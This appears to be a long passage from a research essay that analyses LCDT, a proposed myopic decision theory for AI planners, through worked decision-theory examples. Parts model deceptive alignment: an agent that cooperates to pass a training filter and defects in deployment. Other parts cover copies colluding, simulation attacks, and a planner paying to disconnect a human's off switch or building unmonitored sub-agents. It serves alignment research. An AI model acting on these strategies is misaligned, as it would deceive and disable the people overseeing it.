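The threshold in the factory example was also 0.1, but it applied to a single probability. A planner with q = 0.5 starts the factory even though starting gives it no evidence about its later self. At the button, if the probability is 0.5 whatever the self chooses now, pressing is worth −4 and refraining −5, so the self presses. Superrationality requires a difference between the probabilities given each choice, and in LCDT that difference is always zero.

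A self that cared about the total reward over all episodes wouldn't need superrationality to refrain from pressing, since each press lowers that total by a net 9. An LCDT planner with that goal would also refrain, because the press causes the loss of 10 without going through anyone's decision. So LCDT makes the agent press only if the agent's goal is also short-sighted.

### Agents that learn about their copies from their own acts

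Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about its environment, whereas the "embedded Bayesian agents" that Meulemans and colleagues study hold joint beliefs about both. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own policy and everything else, other agents among them. When the agent acts, it gives more weight to universes in which it acts that way. In many of those universes, other agents act the same way, perhaps because they derive from the same base model or arrived at the same solution to a similar task.

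Meulemans and colleagues call an agent's beliefs "decoupled" if the probability of every universe is the probability of the agent's policy multiplied by the probability of the environment, and "coupled" otherwise. They prove that an embedded agent with decoupled beliefs behaves exactly like an agent that leaves itself out of its model of the world, so any new kind of cooperation has to come from the coupling.

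One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both agents care only about the present round. Each starts with some probability that the other is its copy, and assumes that if the other is not a copy, the other's policy is an independent draw from a common pool.

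Let β be an agent's current probability that it faces a copy, and c the probability that an unrelated agent would cooperate. A copy always does the same as the agent, so the two acts are worth:

- cooperating: 2 × [β + (1 − β)c]
- defecting: 1 + 2 × (1 − β)c

The difference is 2β − 1. The agent therefore cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be its copy.

The probability c has dropped out, so the other agent's general tendency to cooperate makes no difference to an embedded agent. The prior matters here because it determines how much evidence the agent's own act gives about the other's. The prior in LCDT plays nearly the opposite role. When an LCDT planner decides about a factory, what matters is its later self's tendency to finish, and the planner's own act gives no evidence about that.

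Copies can also learn that they are copies. Suppose both agents start with a probability of β = 0.1 that the other is a copy, and in the common pool 5% of policies always defect while the rest choose as if by coin flip. The agents defect at first, but their moves always match, which is more likely between copies. After four rounds of mutual defection, an unrelated agent would have had about an 11% chance of producing the same record, so β rises to just above 0.5 and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

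If they start with β = 0.04, they never cooperate. β never rises above about 0.45, however long they both defect, because the other agent might still be one of the 5% that always defect. The agents are identical in both cases, so the outcome depends entirely on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting probability, because the description of one policy used twice is about half as long as that of two different policies. They prove that a prior that favours short descriptions in this way is always coupled.

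Meulemans and colleagues also define a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its act reveals, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation between copies in a single prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. To show this, they start with a belief that both agents cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and let ε shrink towards zero. However small ε is, an agent that considers defecting concludes that its copy would defect too, so it expects a payoff of 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating.

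An agent could instead believe that each agent defects with probability ε, independently of the other. As ε approaches zero, this belief approaches the same certainty that both cooperate, but it leads to the opposite choice. The agent's own defection is no evidence about what the other will do, so defecting is worth nearly 3. Agents that always cooperate never see what the other does when one of them defects, so their experience can't favour either belief. Similarly, a planner that never starts a factory can't learn what its later self would have done if it had.

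For this reason, Meulemans and colleagues add a stricter "embedded equilibrium", in which all agents share one account of how their policies depend on each other. That account comes from outside the game, for example from genetic kinship or from a designer who makes an agent play against itself. This settles the question when everyone knows how the agents came about, but leaves it open for agents that have to guess.

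A causal decision theorist would reject all of this cooperation, because the copy's act doesn't depend causally on the agent's, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They also chose it because current sequence models estimate how likely one thing is given another and don't easily support causal interventions. Anyone building an LCDT planner on such a model would therefore have to add a way for the planner to ignore what its own acts reveal.

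### Not knowing which self one is

Uncertainty about identity can make a selfish agent generous even if it sees no connection between its choice and anyone else's. Xu and Hubinger give the example of Alice and Bob, two short-sighted players in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. If there is a 50% chance that the rewards go out as if the two had swapped actions, a single defection gives each player 0.5 on average, so cooperating is better whatever the other does.

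An LCDT planner in Alice's position would cooperate too. Her action affects her own reward directly, and she only doesn't know which of the two rewards will be hers.

The classic problem of this type is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver wants to pass one motorway exit and take the next. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

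If the driver leaves at each exit with probability x, his average payoff is 4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)², which is highest at x = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. But when he reaches an exit, he may see a reason to change his plan. Suppose he had planned never to leave, which is worth 1. At an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving now looks worth 2. Piccione and Rubinstein treated this as a conflict between the best plan and the best choice on the road.

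Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the driver controls only the exit he is at, and must take his behaviour at the other as given. If he follows the plan of leaving with probability 1/3, three-fifths of his arrivals at exits are at the first. Leaving is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

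### The driver's problem as a model of deception

Shimi and Hubinger adapted this puzzle to their training-and-deployment problem, which they call (N,M)-Deception after the numbers of training and deployment situations. Suppose there is one of each, and defecting earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment. The best plan made in advance is then to defect with probability 5/8, compared with 1/3 for the driver.

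The method of Aumann, Hart and Perry confirms this. An agent that defects with probability 5/8 always visits training and visits deployment with probability 3/8, so it should assign probability 8/11 to being in training. Defecting is then worth 8/11 × 1 + 3/11 × 4 = 20/11, and cooperating is worth 8/11 × 5/8 × 4, also 20/11. If the agent instead planned to defect with probability 1/3, defecting would be worth 2.2 and cooperating only 0.8, so it would want to defect more often.

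The best probability of defecting falls towards 0 as deployment situations increasingly outnumber training situations, although Shimi and Hubinger suggest that it might approach 1. With one training situation, the best plan is to defect with probability 1/2 if there are two deployment situations and about 0.05 if there are a hundred. An agent with many chances to defect in deployment can be patient, which makes it more likely to get through training.

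The agent's expectation about its other self matters here, as in the factory. The table gives the value of each act in the version with one situation of each kind, if the agent treats its behaviour in the other situation as fixed.

| Expected probability of defecting in the other situation | Value of defecting now | Value of cooperating now | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | defect |
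| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | defect |
| 0.625 | 1.82 | 1.82 | equal |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 2.4 | cooperate |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | cooperate |

In the factory, a planner that is optimistic about its later self takes a step that the later self then completes, so the optimism proves correct. Here almost every expectation leads the agent to act in a way that makes it false. An agent that expects to defect elsewhere will cooperate now, but it faces the same choice in both situations, so it cooperates in both and ends up with 0. An agent that expects to cooperate elsewhere defects straight away. Only an expectation of exactly 5/8 can match what the agent does.

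LCDT avoids this problem only because the overseer counts as an agent. If an automated filter replaced the overseer and the planner's model didn't label the filter as an agent, the planner would compare the values in the table and cooperate whenever its prior assigned a probability above 5/8 to defecting in the other situation.

The result is worse if the planner can recognise training. It can defect now and get 1, or cooperate to pass the filter and rely on its later self to defect and get 4. If it expects its later self to defect with probability q, passing the filter is worth 4q, so it cooperates when q is above 1/4. The later self recognises deployment and does defect. This has the same structure as the factory case, except that the first step is deceptive, and it requires neither superrationality nor any doubt about which self the planner is.

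### Simulated copies

A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, who credited James Lucassen with the idea, described how a hostile agent could exploit an LCDT planner's uncertainty about its identity. The hostile agent could simulate 1,000 copies of the planner and reward each copy for an act it wants. If the original can't rule out being one of the copies, it may perform that act in the real world.

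Suppose the planner thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any one of 1,000 simulated copies. The original gets 5 for doing its job, while a simulated copy gets 0.01 for doing what the simulator wants. The expected value of doing the job is 5/1,001, or about 0.005, and the expected value of doing what the simulator wants is 10/1,001, or about 0.01. The original therefore neglects its job for a reward that only the copies can receive.

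Cutting links doesn't prevent this if a simple program checks each copy's act and gives the reward, because no agent's decision then comes between the act and the reward. If the simulator watched the copies and decided whether to reward them, LCDT would cut the link into that decision and the offer would have no effect. But a simulator that understood LCDT could have a program decide instead. The commenter thought a solution would need either better beliefs about being in a simulation or a different decision theory.

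Better beliefs would help only up to a point. With the rewards above, the planner does its job as long as it puts the probability of being simulated below about 99.8%. If the simulator raised the simulated reward to 50, the planner would give in once that probability reached about 9%. The simulator may be able to offer larger simulated rewards without using more resources, so the planner would need either to assign a very low probability to being in such a simulation or to limit the rewards it takes seriously.

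The cut does help if the simulator is the agent's past self. Xu and Hubinger imagine a choice between two buttons. One ends the run and gives the present self a reward of 1. The other takes 1 from the present self and gives 10 to the previous self. The present self would normally choose the first, but it might suspect that its past self is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. In that case, its choice would matter only through the past self's decision. An LCDT planner ignores such influence, so it presses the first button.

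Xu and Hubinger suggested looking for a "dumb decision theory" that would always defect against copies, refuse such deals and never doubt who it is. LCDT does the first two in these examples but has no rule for the third. A commenter on their post added that certainty about one's identity wouldn't be enough, because an agent can be certain that it is in a simulation. The designers need the agent to hold a more specific belief, roughly that humans built it and that no other intelligence arranged for those humans to exist.

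### A learner that plays against its past self

A learning system can cooperate with itself without reasoning about copies. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
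|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next one, so the game is a milder version of the button. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0.

The agent couldn't see its previous action. Its policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, and the training algorithm gave no weight to future rewards. Agents trained this way almost always learned to defect, as the designer of a myopic system would want.

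Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and frequent replacements, the agents often cooperated more than they defected, although each learner's training was as short-sighted as before.

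Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations. The outer process may evaluate learners over a longer period than the learners optimize over. It may also favor cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, and so has a higher reward. Suppose one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting. It gets 0.5 at first, so the process copies it. On the next step, its earlier defection lowers its reward to −0.5, which makes it a candidate for replacement.

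The researchers tested the explanations separately. To isolate the longer period, they used a different outer process that maximised total reward over a period, and cooperation appeared only when that period was longer than one step. To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer process and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Their version chose at random on 10% of steps and again gave no weight to the future.

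In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time, and this behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. But it depended on an artificial start, in which the agent had one invented memory of defecting after a defection and its first round followed cooperation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect.

In the cooperative runs, the estimates for the two actions stayed close together, near −0.07, probably because of the rewards. While the agent is cooperating, an occasional defection usually earns 0.5, which raises the estimate for defecting. When the agent then switches to defecting, it starts to earn −0.5 per step and the estimate falls again. The agent therefore keeps returning to cooperation, although it has no model of itself, its past or its copies.

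Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the game at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, and gains nothing itself. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning runs mostly cooperated. Population-based training came close to the ordinary results, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training led to faster and larger changes in users' interests.

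Shimi and Hubinger cite these experiments as a reason not to define myopia by a discount rate of zero. The experiments support that point but are weaker evidence of how common the effect is, because the games were tiny and the Q-learning result needed a special start. A later commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects reward-seeking agents to learn to defect under a common kind of training that reinforces individual actions according to their reward, as long as they meet similar situations in training. The commenter sees more risk of collusion when training selects between whole policies, as population-based training does.

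More recent experiments have mostly studied learners that give some weight to future rewards. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports that a Q-learner playing against itself can move from constant defection to a cooperative policy if it starts with optimistic estimates. That learner had a discount factor of 0.6, whereas Krueger and colleagues used zero. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), two learners cooperate when both value past experience and take a long-term view, and defection prevails when they are myopic.

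In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cooperate in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma by varying their opponents. The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies, without being told which they faced. They learned to identify the kind of opponent they faced and adapt to it during the game. This made them open to extortion, in which an opponent pushes them to cooperate on unfair terms. When two agents both tried to extort each other, they pushed each other into cooperating. Agents that trained only against other learners, or that knew whom they faced, learned to defect.

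This cooperation depends on each agent's actions changing what the other does later in the game. An LCDT planner would not count this influence, so it would have no reason to try extortion and would defect in every round.

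## Whether such a prior is a coherent belief

An LCDT planner has to assign probabilities to its own decisions. It gives its later self a fixed chance q of finishing the factory. If it follows the cutting rule literally, it also needs probabilities for the decision it is making now, because it averages its later self's response over its current options, weighted by their probabilities. Some philosophers argue that nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to a choice while still making it.

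### Betting on one's own choice

Betting is a standard way to measure degrees of belief. If someone will pay at most 6 for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains, their probability of rain is 0.6. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace this method to Frank Ramsey and explain why it fails for a choice the person is still making. A ticket on one's own act adds a reward for doing it, so the price someone will pay shows what they want rather than what they expect to do.

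Wolfgang Spohn made a similar argument in 1977. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, gives numbers that fit this case. A woman would rather stay in than go for a walk, and it would take a profit of more than 4 to change her mind. One ticket costs 10 and pays 15 if she walks. The profit is 5, so she buys it and walks. Another costs 4 and pays 6, for a profit of only 2, so she turns it down. Both tickets cost two-thirds of the prize, so someone betting on a probability would treat them alike. Spohn also argued more simply that people choose the act they like best however probable it was, so the probability doesn't affect the choice.

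*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a related argument. Suppose an agent prefers option *a* to option *b* and can also buy a ticket that pays a prize if it chooses *a*. It can always choose *a* and collect the prize, so it loses nothing by paying any price up to the prize's full value. If prices measure probabilities, it must be certain that it will choose *a*. Levi also holds that an agent can't deliberate about an option it is certain not to take, so *b* was not an option, and a theory of rational choice would then have no bad options to reject.

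Rabinowicz objects that a combination can be worth choosing when one part of it isn't. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, an agent that doubts it will choose *a* has reason not to pay the full prize for the ticket. Levi replies that this doubt doesn't apply, because an option is something the agent is sure to carry out if it chooses it.

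Rabinowicz grants that bets can't measure the probability of a choice still under consideration, since offering a bet changes what the agent is likely to do, but he concludes that the probability can exist without a matching bet. It may also be useful, because an option that looks both unattractive and improbable deserves less thought. Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), which rebuts many of the main arguments for the ban and suggests several theoretical roles for such probabilities. According to Vavova, he thinks the ban has absurd consequences and conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory.

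The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Levi allows an agent to assign probabilities to its own immediate acts as long as it doesn't use them to calculate the expected values of its options. He considers them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, but doesn't claim that they are contradictory. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that agents do have beliefs about their immediate acts, but that by deliberating they can create evidence that outweighs any earlier evidence. If someone who has refused dessert every night for a year decides to order one tonight, that decision is better evidence of what they will do than the year of refusals. Liu and Price think the disagreement between Joyce and Levi is largely about whether to call an intention a belief.

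Liu and Price also point out that an agent can easily acquire these probabilities. A person's phone assistant, for example, might keep its own estimates of what that person will do. If we count the person and the phone as one agent, that agent has probabilities for its present choices. An LCDT planner with a stored prior is in a similar position, so the question is how it may use those probabilities.

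LCDT uses a planner's probabilities for its own present choice in the way that Levi rules out. Under the literal rule, the planner starts the factory if its prior gives that choice a probability of 0.3, but not if the prior gives it 0.05, so the planner's forecast of its choice determines the choice. Joyce's view doesn't support this either, because Joyce lets a deliberating agent override the forecast, whereas LCDT keeps the prior fixed.

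Ordinary CDT's advice can also depend on such forecasts. Gallow gives an example in *Decision and foreknowledge*. Your fairy godmother, whose predictions are extremely reliable, has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus and left a cake in the city she predicted. The more likely you think you are to go to Aleppo, the more likely the cake is to be there, so CDT favours whichever trip you already expect to make. Gallow considers this kind of dependence a problem for CDT, although he thinks there is something right about the advice.

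The literal LCDT planner treats its factory like the cake, but with less justification. The cake is in place before you choose, whereas the later self hasn't decided yet and will respond to what the planner does. You can notice yourself leaning towards Aleppo and raise your probability of going there, but the planner can't revise its prior in this way, so a prior of 0.05 stays at 0.05.

### Whether the ban covers later decisions

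Levi applies his ban only to the choice an agent is making now. As Rabinowicz reports his view, people can predict their own later choices just as they predict anyone else's. Ramsey had made a similar exception. He thought that people can wonder whether they will manage to stick to a course of action, though "only by dissociating one's future self". An LCDT planner does this when it gives its later self a separate decision node.

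Not everyone has accepted the exception for later choices. In 1978 Spohn seemed to extend the ban on probabilities to later choices, though by 1999 he allowed probabilities for them. Frederic Schick thinks a person can agonise over a later choice in advance, which already makes it an option.

Rabinowicz uses a game for two players, X and Y, to show what the wider ban would rule out. X can end the game at once, with 9 for each player, or pass the move to Y. Y can end it with 0 for each or pass the move back. X then makes the last choice, which gives each player either 10 or 0. Suppose X is sure that Y will pass. If X expects to choose 10 with probability p, passing is worth 10p, so X should pass only if p is above 0.9. X has to predict X's own last choice to make this comparison, just as a planner deciding whether to start a factory has to predict their own later choice.

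Rabinowicz notes that the exception is limited, however, because the ban extends to any event whose probability depends on the present choice. The agent could work backwards from such an event to the choice. For example, suppose the planner knows that its later self will finish the factory if it is half-built and otherwise won't. If the planner gives finishing a probability of 0.3, it has implicitly given starting today the same probability.

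LCDT's cut removes this problem. If the later self finishes with probability 0.5 whatever the planner does now, that number carries no information about the present decision. So the independence assumption, though false, makes q a probability that even Levi permits, provided that designers set q directly and the planner doesn't derive it from a forecast of its present act. But Levi also permits a separate probability of finishing for each present act, which is more accurate. LCDT discards these conditional probabilities, which a CDT planner uses.

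### Professor Procrastinate

Even if a planner may predict its later choices, it isn't obvious that it should plan around those predictions. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a case in which neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you they will use it to make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You predict that you will walk, but you haven't decided to. A decision would also give you a view of your future, but one based on your reasons for walking rather than on evidence that you will. A planner could either predict its later steps or decide on them.

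The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the best-known example in 1986. Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be the worst outcome, because if he declines, someone else will write a decent review.

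Jackson and Pargetter hold that the professor should decline. Their view is called actualism because it judges an act by what the person would actually do afterwards. Its best argument is practical. A friend who knew the professor well would tell him to decline, because if he accepts on the grounds that he could write the review, he knowingly brings about the worst result, and the book's author gains nothing from his ability to write it.

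Possibilists hold that the professor should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Only his own later choice would prevent him from writing the review. If his laziness excused him from accepting, people could escape obligations by being unreliable, and the least reliable would escape the most. Actualism also implies that he ought to accept and write, yet ought not to accept, an odd pair of verdicts that Jackson and Pargetter endorse.

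*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) takes a position between these views. It argues that the objections to planning around one's own expected conduct don't justify ruling it out completely, but that the standards an ideally rational and strong-willed person would follow still carry some weight for everyone else. On this view, the professor may have good reason to decline but still be at fault for needing to.

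Levi's argument also counts against treating the whole plan as a single option, because he denies that a series of decisions is equivalent to one choice among complete plans. When the professor answers the invitation, he can't yet choose to write the review. He can only predict whether he will choose to later.

LCDT resembles actualism because it takes later choices as given. Suppose accepting is worth 10 if the professor writes the review and 0 if he doesn't. Declining is worth 6 because the journal's software will then print a decent review it has on file. (The software replaces the original story's editor, who finds another reviewer, because an LCDT planner would ignore its influence on the editor.) If the professor would write the review with probability 0.1 after accepting, an actualist values accepting at 1 and tells him to decline. An LCDT planner with q = 0.1 also values accepting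 at 1 and declines.

A reliable professor would write the review with probability 0.9 if he accepted. Accepting is worth 9, so actualists and possibilists both say he should accept. A literal LCDT planner might give accepting a prior probability of 0.5. It gives no probability to writing the review after declining, so its overall probability of writing is 0.45. It therefore values accepting at 4.5 and declines. Neither view supports declining, because the planner could write the review and probably would if it accepted.

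The planner can also err in the other direction. If designers set q at 0.7 for a planner that would write the review only one time in ten, it values accepting at 7, so it accepts and gets 1 on average. A possibilist would also accept, but because the planner is able to write the review, whatever the value of q.

Actualism depends on the answer to "what would I do later if I did this now?" LCDT instead uses the same forecast of later behavior whatever the agent does now. The do-nothing prior is the extreme case, and it makes the reliable professor decline every review, although he has no weakness to plan around.

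### The burned kite

If the planner's expectations about other agents stay fixed whatever it does, it will make bizarre predictions about what follows some of its acts. In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Joe Collman imagines a planner that meets a man flying a kite. The planner can remark on the weather or burn the kite. The man can move the kite left, move it right, or gesture angrily.

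Suppose the planner's prior gives burning the kite a probability of 0.1, so the man has a 0.9 chance of still having a kite to fly. LCDT fixes that chance, so the planner must still expect the man to have a kite with probability 0.9 when it considers burning it. Collman saw only two ways to make sense of this. Either the planner believes that its fire does nothing, or it can be both 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the man is still flying it.

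He thought the problem would spread to almost everything the planner does. Nearly any act changes what somebody can do later, if only slightly, so a planner that believed it had no influence on anyone's options would have to believe it influenced nothing. He asked for an example in which the planner changes a person's options and still reaches sensible conclusions. Shimi answered that there was none, and that the planner didn't need to handle such cases to be useful, because simulating HCH doesn't require changing anyone's options.

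Gallow's account of ordinary "what if" reasoning is that when we imagine a different choice, we hold fixed whatever that choice doesn't affect. For example, if you refuse a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, you would have won by betting, because your bet has no effect on the coin. By that standard, LCDT's fault is that it also holds fixed some things that the choice does affect, including what the man does after his kite burns.

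Holtman replied that the result is odd but not contradictory. In the planner's model, the man keeps making the right gestures to steer a kite that isn't there, perhaps with a rope in his hand. Holtman pointed out that a causal model, even one altered by LCDT, gives a score for any act, so the planner can still evaluate burning the kite.

This answers the charge of logical contradiction, and Collman agreed that the model is consistent on its own terms. But it lacks a clear connection to any real situation. It may also give its learned functions inputs unlike any in their training data, so a score can be easy to calculate but meaningless. Holtman accepted this risk but thought that some kinds of "garbage" in the model could be useful if they removed dangerous incentives and left the agent good at its job. In his designs, the altered model gives the agent different software and leaves the physical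 world unchanged, which he considers more plausible than a man flying a missing kite.

The score can also depend on an arbitrary choice in drawing the graph. Collman compares a model in which the kite exists if nobody burned it with one in which it exists if its owner could fly it. In the real world, these conditions are either both true or both false. After the cut, the kite is gone in the first model but can survive the fire in the second.

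Collman suggested repairing this by routing every effect of the planner's act through a node that predicts what other agents will be able to do, and having the planner treat that node as part of an agent. The planner's predictions would then be consistent with each other, but it would expect its attempt to burn the kite to fail. Collman worried that such a planner would think its actions did almost nothing. In the factory example, starting changes what the later self can do, so this planner would see no point in starting.

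Hubinger was willing to accept the strange predictions. The planner learns about the world separately from making decisions, so these predictions appear only at decision time and don't damage what it knows. But they can still affect its behaviour, since it chooses all its acts at decision time. Collman's planner, which deletes itself to free disk space, may know that a deleted agent builds nothing. Yet in the model it uses to decide, its deleted self keeps working, just as the man keeps flying his kite.

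Hubinger expected people to catch this fault in training, and also argued that a planner whose only goal is to match HCH's output wouldn't delete itself, because HCH wouldn't. The only thing such a planner could influence without going through an agent is the gap between its own next output and HCH's.

Collman then argued that, to simulate people well, the planner might have to build parts that themselves count as agents. It would then ignore some of the effects of adjusting those parts, and so misjudge which adjustments improve the simulation. For example, an adjustment might make a result 99% likely through one part of the model while the prior kept it at 50% through another. Hubinger agreed that this was "a real concern with LCDT". He hoped the planner could simulate people without creating agents inside itself, which would be safer, but conceded there might be no efficient way to do so.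 The strange predictions could therefore affect even the narrow job that Shimi and Hubinger had in mind for LCDT.

### The prior as part of the goal

LCDT can also be read as specifying what the planner cares about. On this reading, the planner gives no weight to results it would bring about by changing what an agent does, but it has no false belief about the kite or its later self. Similarly, a person might believe that bribes work and still want to win an election without bribing voters. This reading fits well with Hubinger's remark that the planner should know about these causal chains but not care about them.

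The reading also explains why the planner might keep the cut as it learns more. Evidence can correct a false belief, but learning that an act influences people gives the planner no reason to start caring about that influence. One commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* worried that a planner would relearn its influence from statistics. Although it believes it can't influence people, it might still notice that they did what it wanted in 90% of past cases where a similar agent took a certain action. Shimi replied that this would happen only in an imperfect version of LCDT, because a true LCDT planner ignores the connection when it decides.

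But q then becomes a weight in the planner's goal rather than a forecast. It determines how much a half-built factory counts, and the planner no longer literally expects its later self to finish. The kite objection no longer applies, because a weight doesn't have to agree with what the planner believes. A weight also can't be accurate or inaccurate, so the planner's record of finishing factories gives it no reason to change q.

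The comparison with the election is also imperfect. Suppose q = 0.5, and a machine sells a ticket for 3 that pays 8 if the planner starts a factory and doesn't finish it. The planner values starting without a ticket at 4 and starting with one at 5 + 4 − 1 − 3 = 5, so it buys the ticket. Its later self then finishes the factory, because finishing brings 10 and abandoning it would bring only 8. The ticket pays nothing, so the planner ends up with 6 instead of the 9 it would have had without the ticket.

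A planner that used accurate forecasts and merely refused to benefit from influencing agents wouldn't buy the ticket, because it would know that the factory would be finished. LCDT buys it because q affects how the planner values everything that depends on its later self, including a simple bet. So the planner's goal would have to be the strange one of doing well against an imaginary later self that finishes half the time.

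On this reading, the planner deletes itself because its goal counts the freed disk space but not the loss of its later work, rather than because it mistakenly expects to go on working. Better information wouldn't stop it, so the designers would have to change the goal, for example by adding a direct penalty for deletion.

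## Whether the priors that permit long-term plans can be ruled out

If designers can set an LCDT planner's prior, they might look for one under which no long-term plan seems worth starting. The planner could expect to do nothing later, to act at random, or to meet the worst possible response. Each of these priors stops some plans but permits others.

### Expecting to do nothing

Byrnes's do-nothing prior blocks the factory, along with every other plan that can't succeed without the planner's own later work, however large the payoff.

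But the planner can still start anything that needs no further attention. Suppose it could spend 6 on a machine that builds and runs the factory by itself, for the same final value of 10. A planner with q = 1 prefers the ordinary factory, worth 9, to the machine, worth 4. Under the do-nothing prior, the ordinary factory looks worth −1 and the machine still looks worth 4, so the planner switches on the machine. This is worse for oversight because people have a week to step in before the later self finishes the ordinary factory, while the machine builds it without pausing.

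If the machine makes choices of its own and the planner's model labels it as an agent, LCDT cuts the links to those choices, which may remove the incentive. The incentive remains if the machine is too simple to be labeled an agent. Holtman describes a related problem with his own designs, where an agent with a stop button could build a second agent without one. He considers the general problem of stopping such sub-agents unsolved.

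The do-nothing prior also covers only the planner's own actions. If the planner assigns probability 0.5 to a neighbour finishing any half-built factory, starting one is worth 4, the same as when it assigned that probability to finishing the factory itself.

Byrnes worried about the opposite fault, that the prior would prevent useful thinking. Gathering background knowledge, for example, takes effort now and is useful only if the planner uses it later, which this planner doesn't expect to do. But if it expects to go on making decisions as it does now, Byrnes wrote, "we're back to long-term planning". Shimi replied that an LCDT planner could still think when simulating another system, but agreed that Byrnes's worry applied to one that has to solve problems directly.

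Designers could count all the thinking that leads up to an answer as one decision, so that the prior takes effect only after the answer. The planner could then do research, but it could also carry out any plan that fits inside that one decision.

### Expecting random actions

A uniform prior gives every available action the same probability at each later step. If there are m actions per step and a plan needs one exact sequence of n − 1 later actions, the planner gives that sequence a probability of 1/mⁿ⁻¹. When the first step costs c and the completed plan pays V, the planner doesn't start if

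mⁿ⁻¹ ≥ V/c.

With ten actions per step and a payoff of a million times the cost, six later steps are enough to block the plan. With five, the expected payoff is still ten times the cost. The number of steps needed depends on how the planner's model divides up its actions. If the only options at each step are "work" and "rest", blocking the same plan takes 20 later steps.

A bigger weakness is that most goals can be reached in more than one way. Suppose the six later steps are jobs that the planner can do in any order. Then 720 of the million possible sequences complete the plan, and the expected payoff is 720 times the cost. Or suppose the jobs have a fixed order, but there is no deadline and wrong actions do no harm. If the planner expects to make 100 more decisions, each with a one in ten chance of doing the next job, it has about a 94% chance of finishing all six. It will start even if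 the payoff is only slightly larger than the cost. So the uniform prior is least effective against plans that can still succeed despite mistakes and delays, which are also the plans that people would find hardest to disrupt.

The prior can also give the planner a reason to protect its work. Suppose a person will choose among ten actions, one of which is to switch off a factory worth 100. Under a uniform prior, the planner expects to lose 10, so it will accept a loss of up to 10 to disconnect the switch. LCDT allows this, as it allowed the planner to swap the wires behind two buttons.

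In a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman suggested a random prior for another purpose. He imagined a football-playing planner that kicks better to the left. If its prior favours kicking left, the goalkeeper in its model usually runs left, and the planner may kick right to surprise him. With a random prior, the goalkeeper would have no such expectation for the planner to exploit. Shimi pointed out that the goalkeeper must move before seeing the kick, so there would be no link from the kick to the goalkeeper for LCDT to cut, and the prior would have no effect. Holtman agreed that his argument needs a repeated game, in which the goalkeeper learns from earlier kicks.

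### Expecting the worst

Shimi and Hubinger called Nash LCDT's worst-case assumption paranoid and also objected that it often makes the planner indifferent. If the planner's reward depends on a person's approval, it expects disapproval whatever it answers, so no answer looks better than another. However, ordinary LCDT is indifferent in the same benchmark problems. The stronger objection is that a Nash LCDT planner is less productive because it can never count on help, even from a later self that would almost certainly provide it.

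Expecting the worst doesn't reliably stop the planner from starting the factory either. Suppose the contractor charges a flat fee of 3, even for an empty site. If the planner starts, the worst its later self can do is abandon the factory, for a total of −1. If the planner waits, the worst its later self can do is hire the contractor for an empty site, for a total of −3. A planner that compares these worst cases starts the factory.

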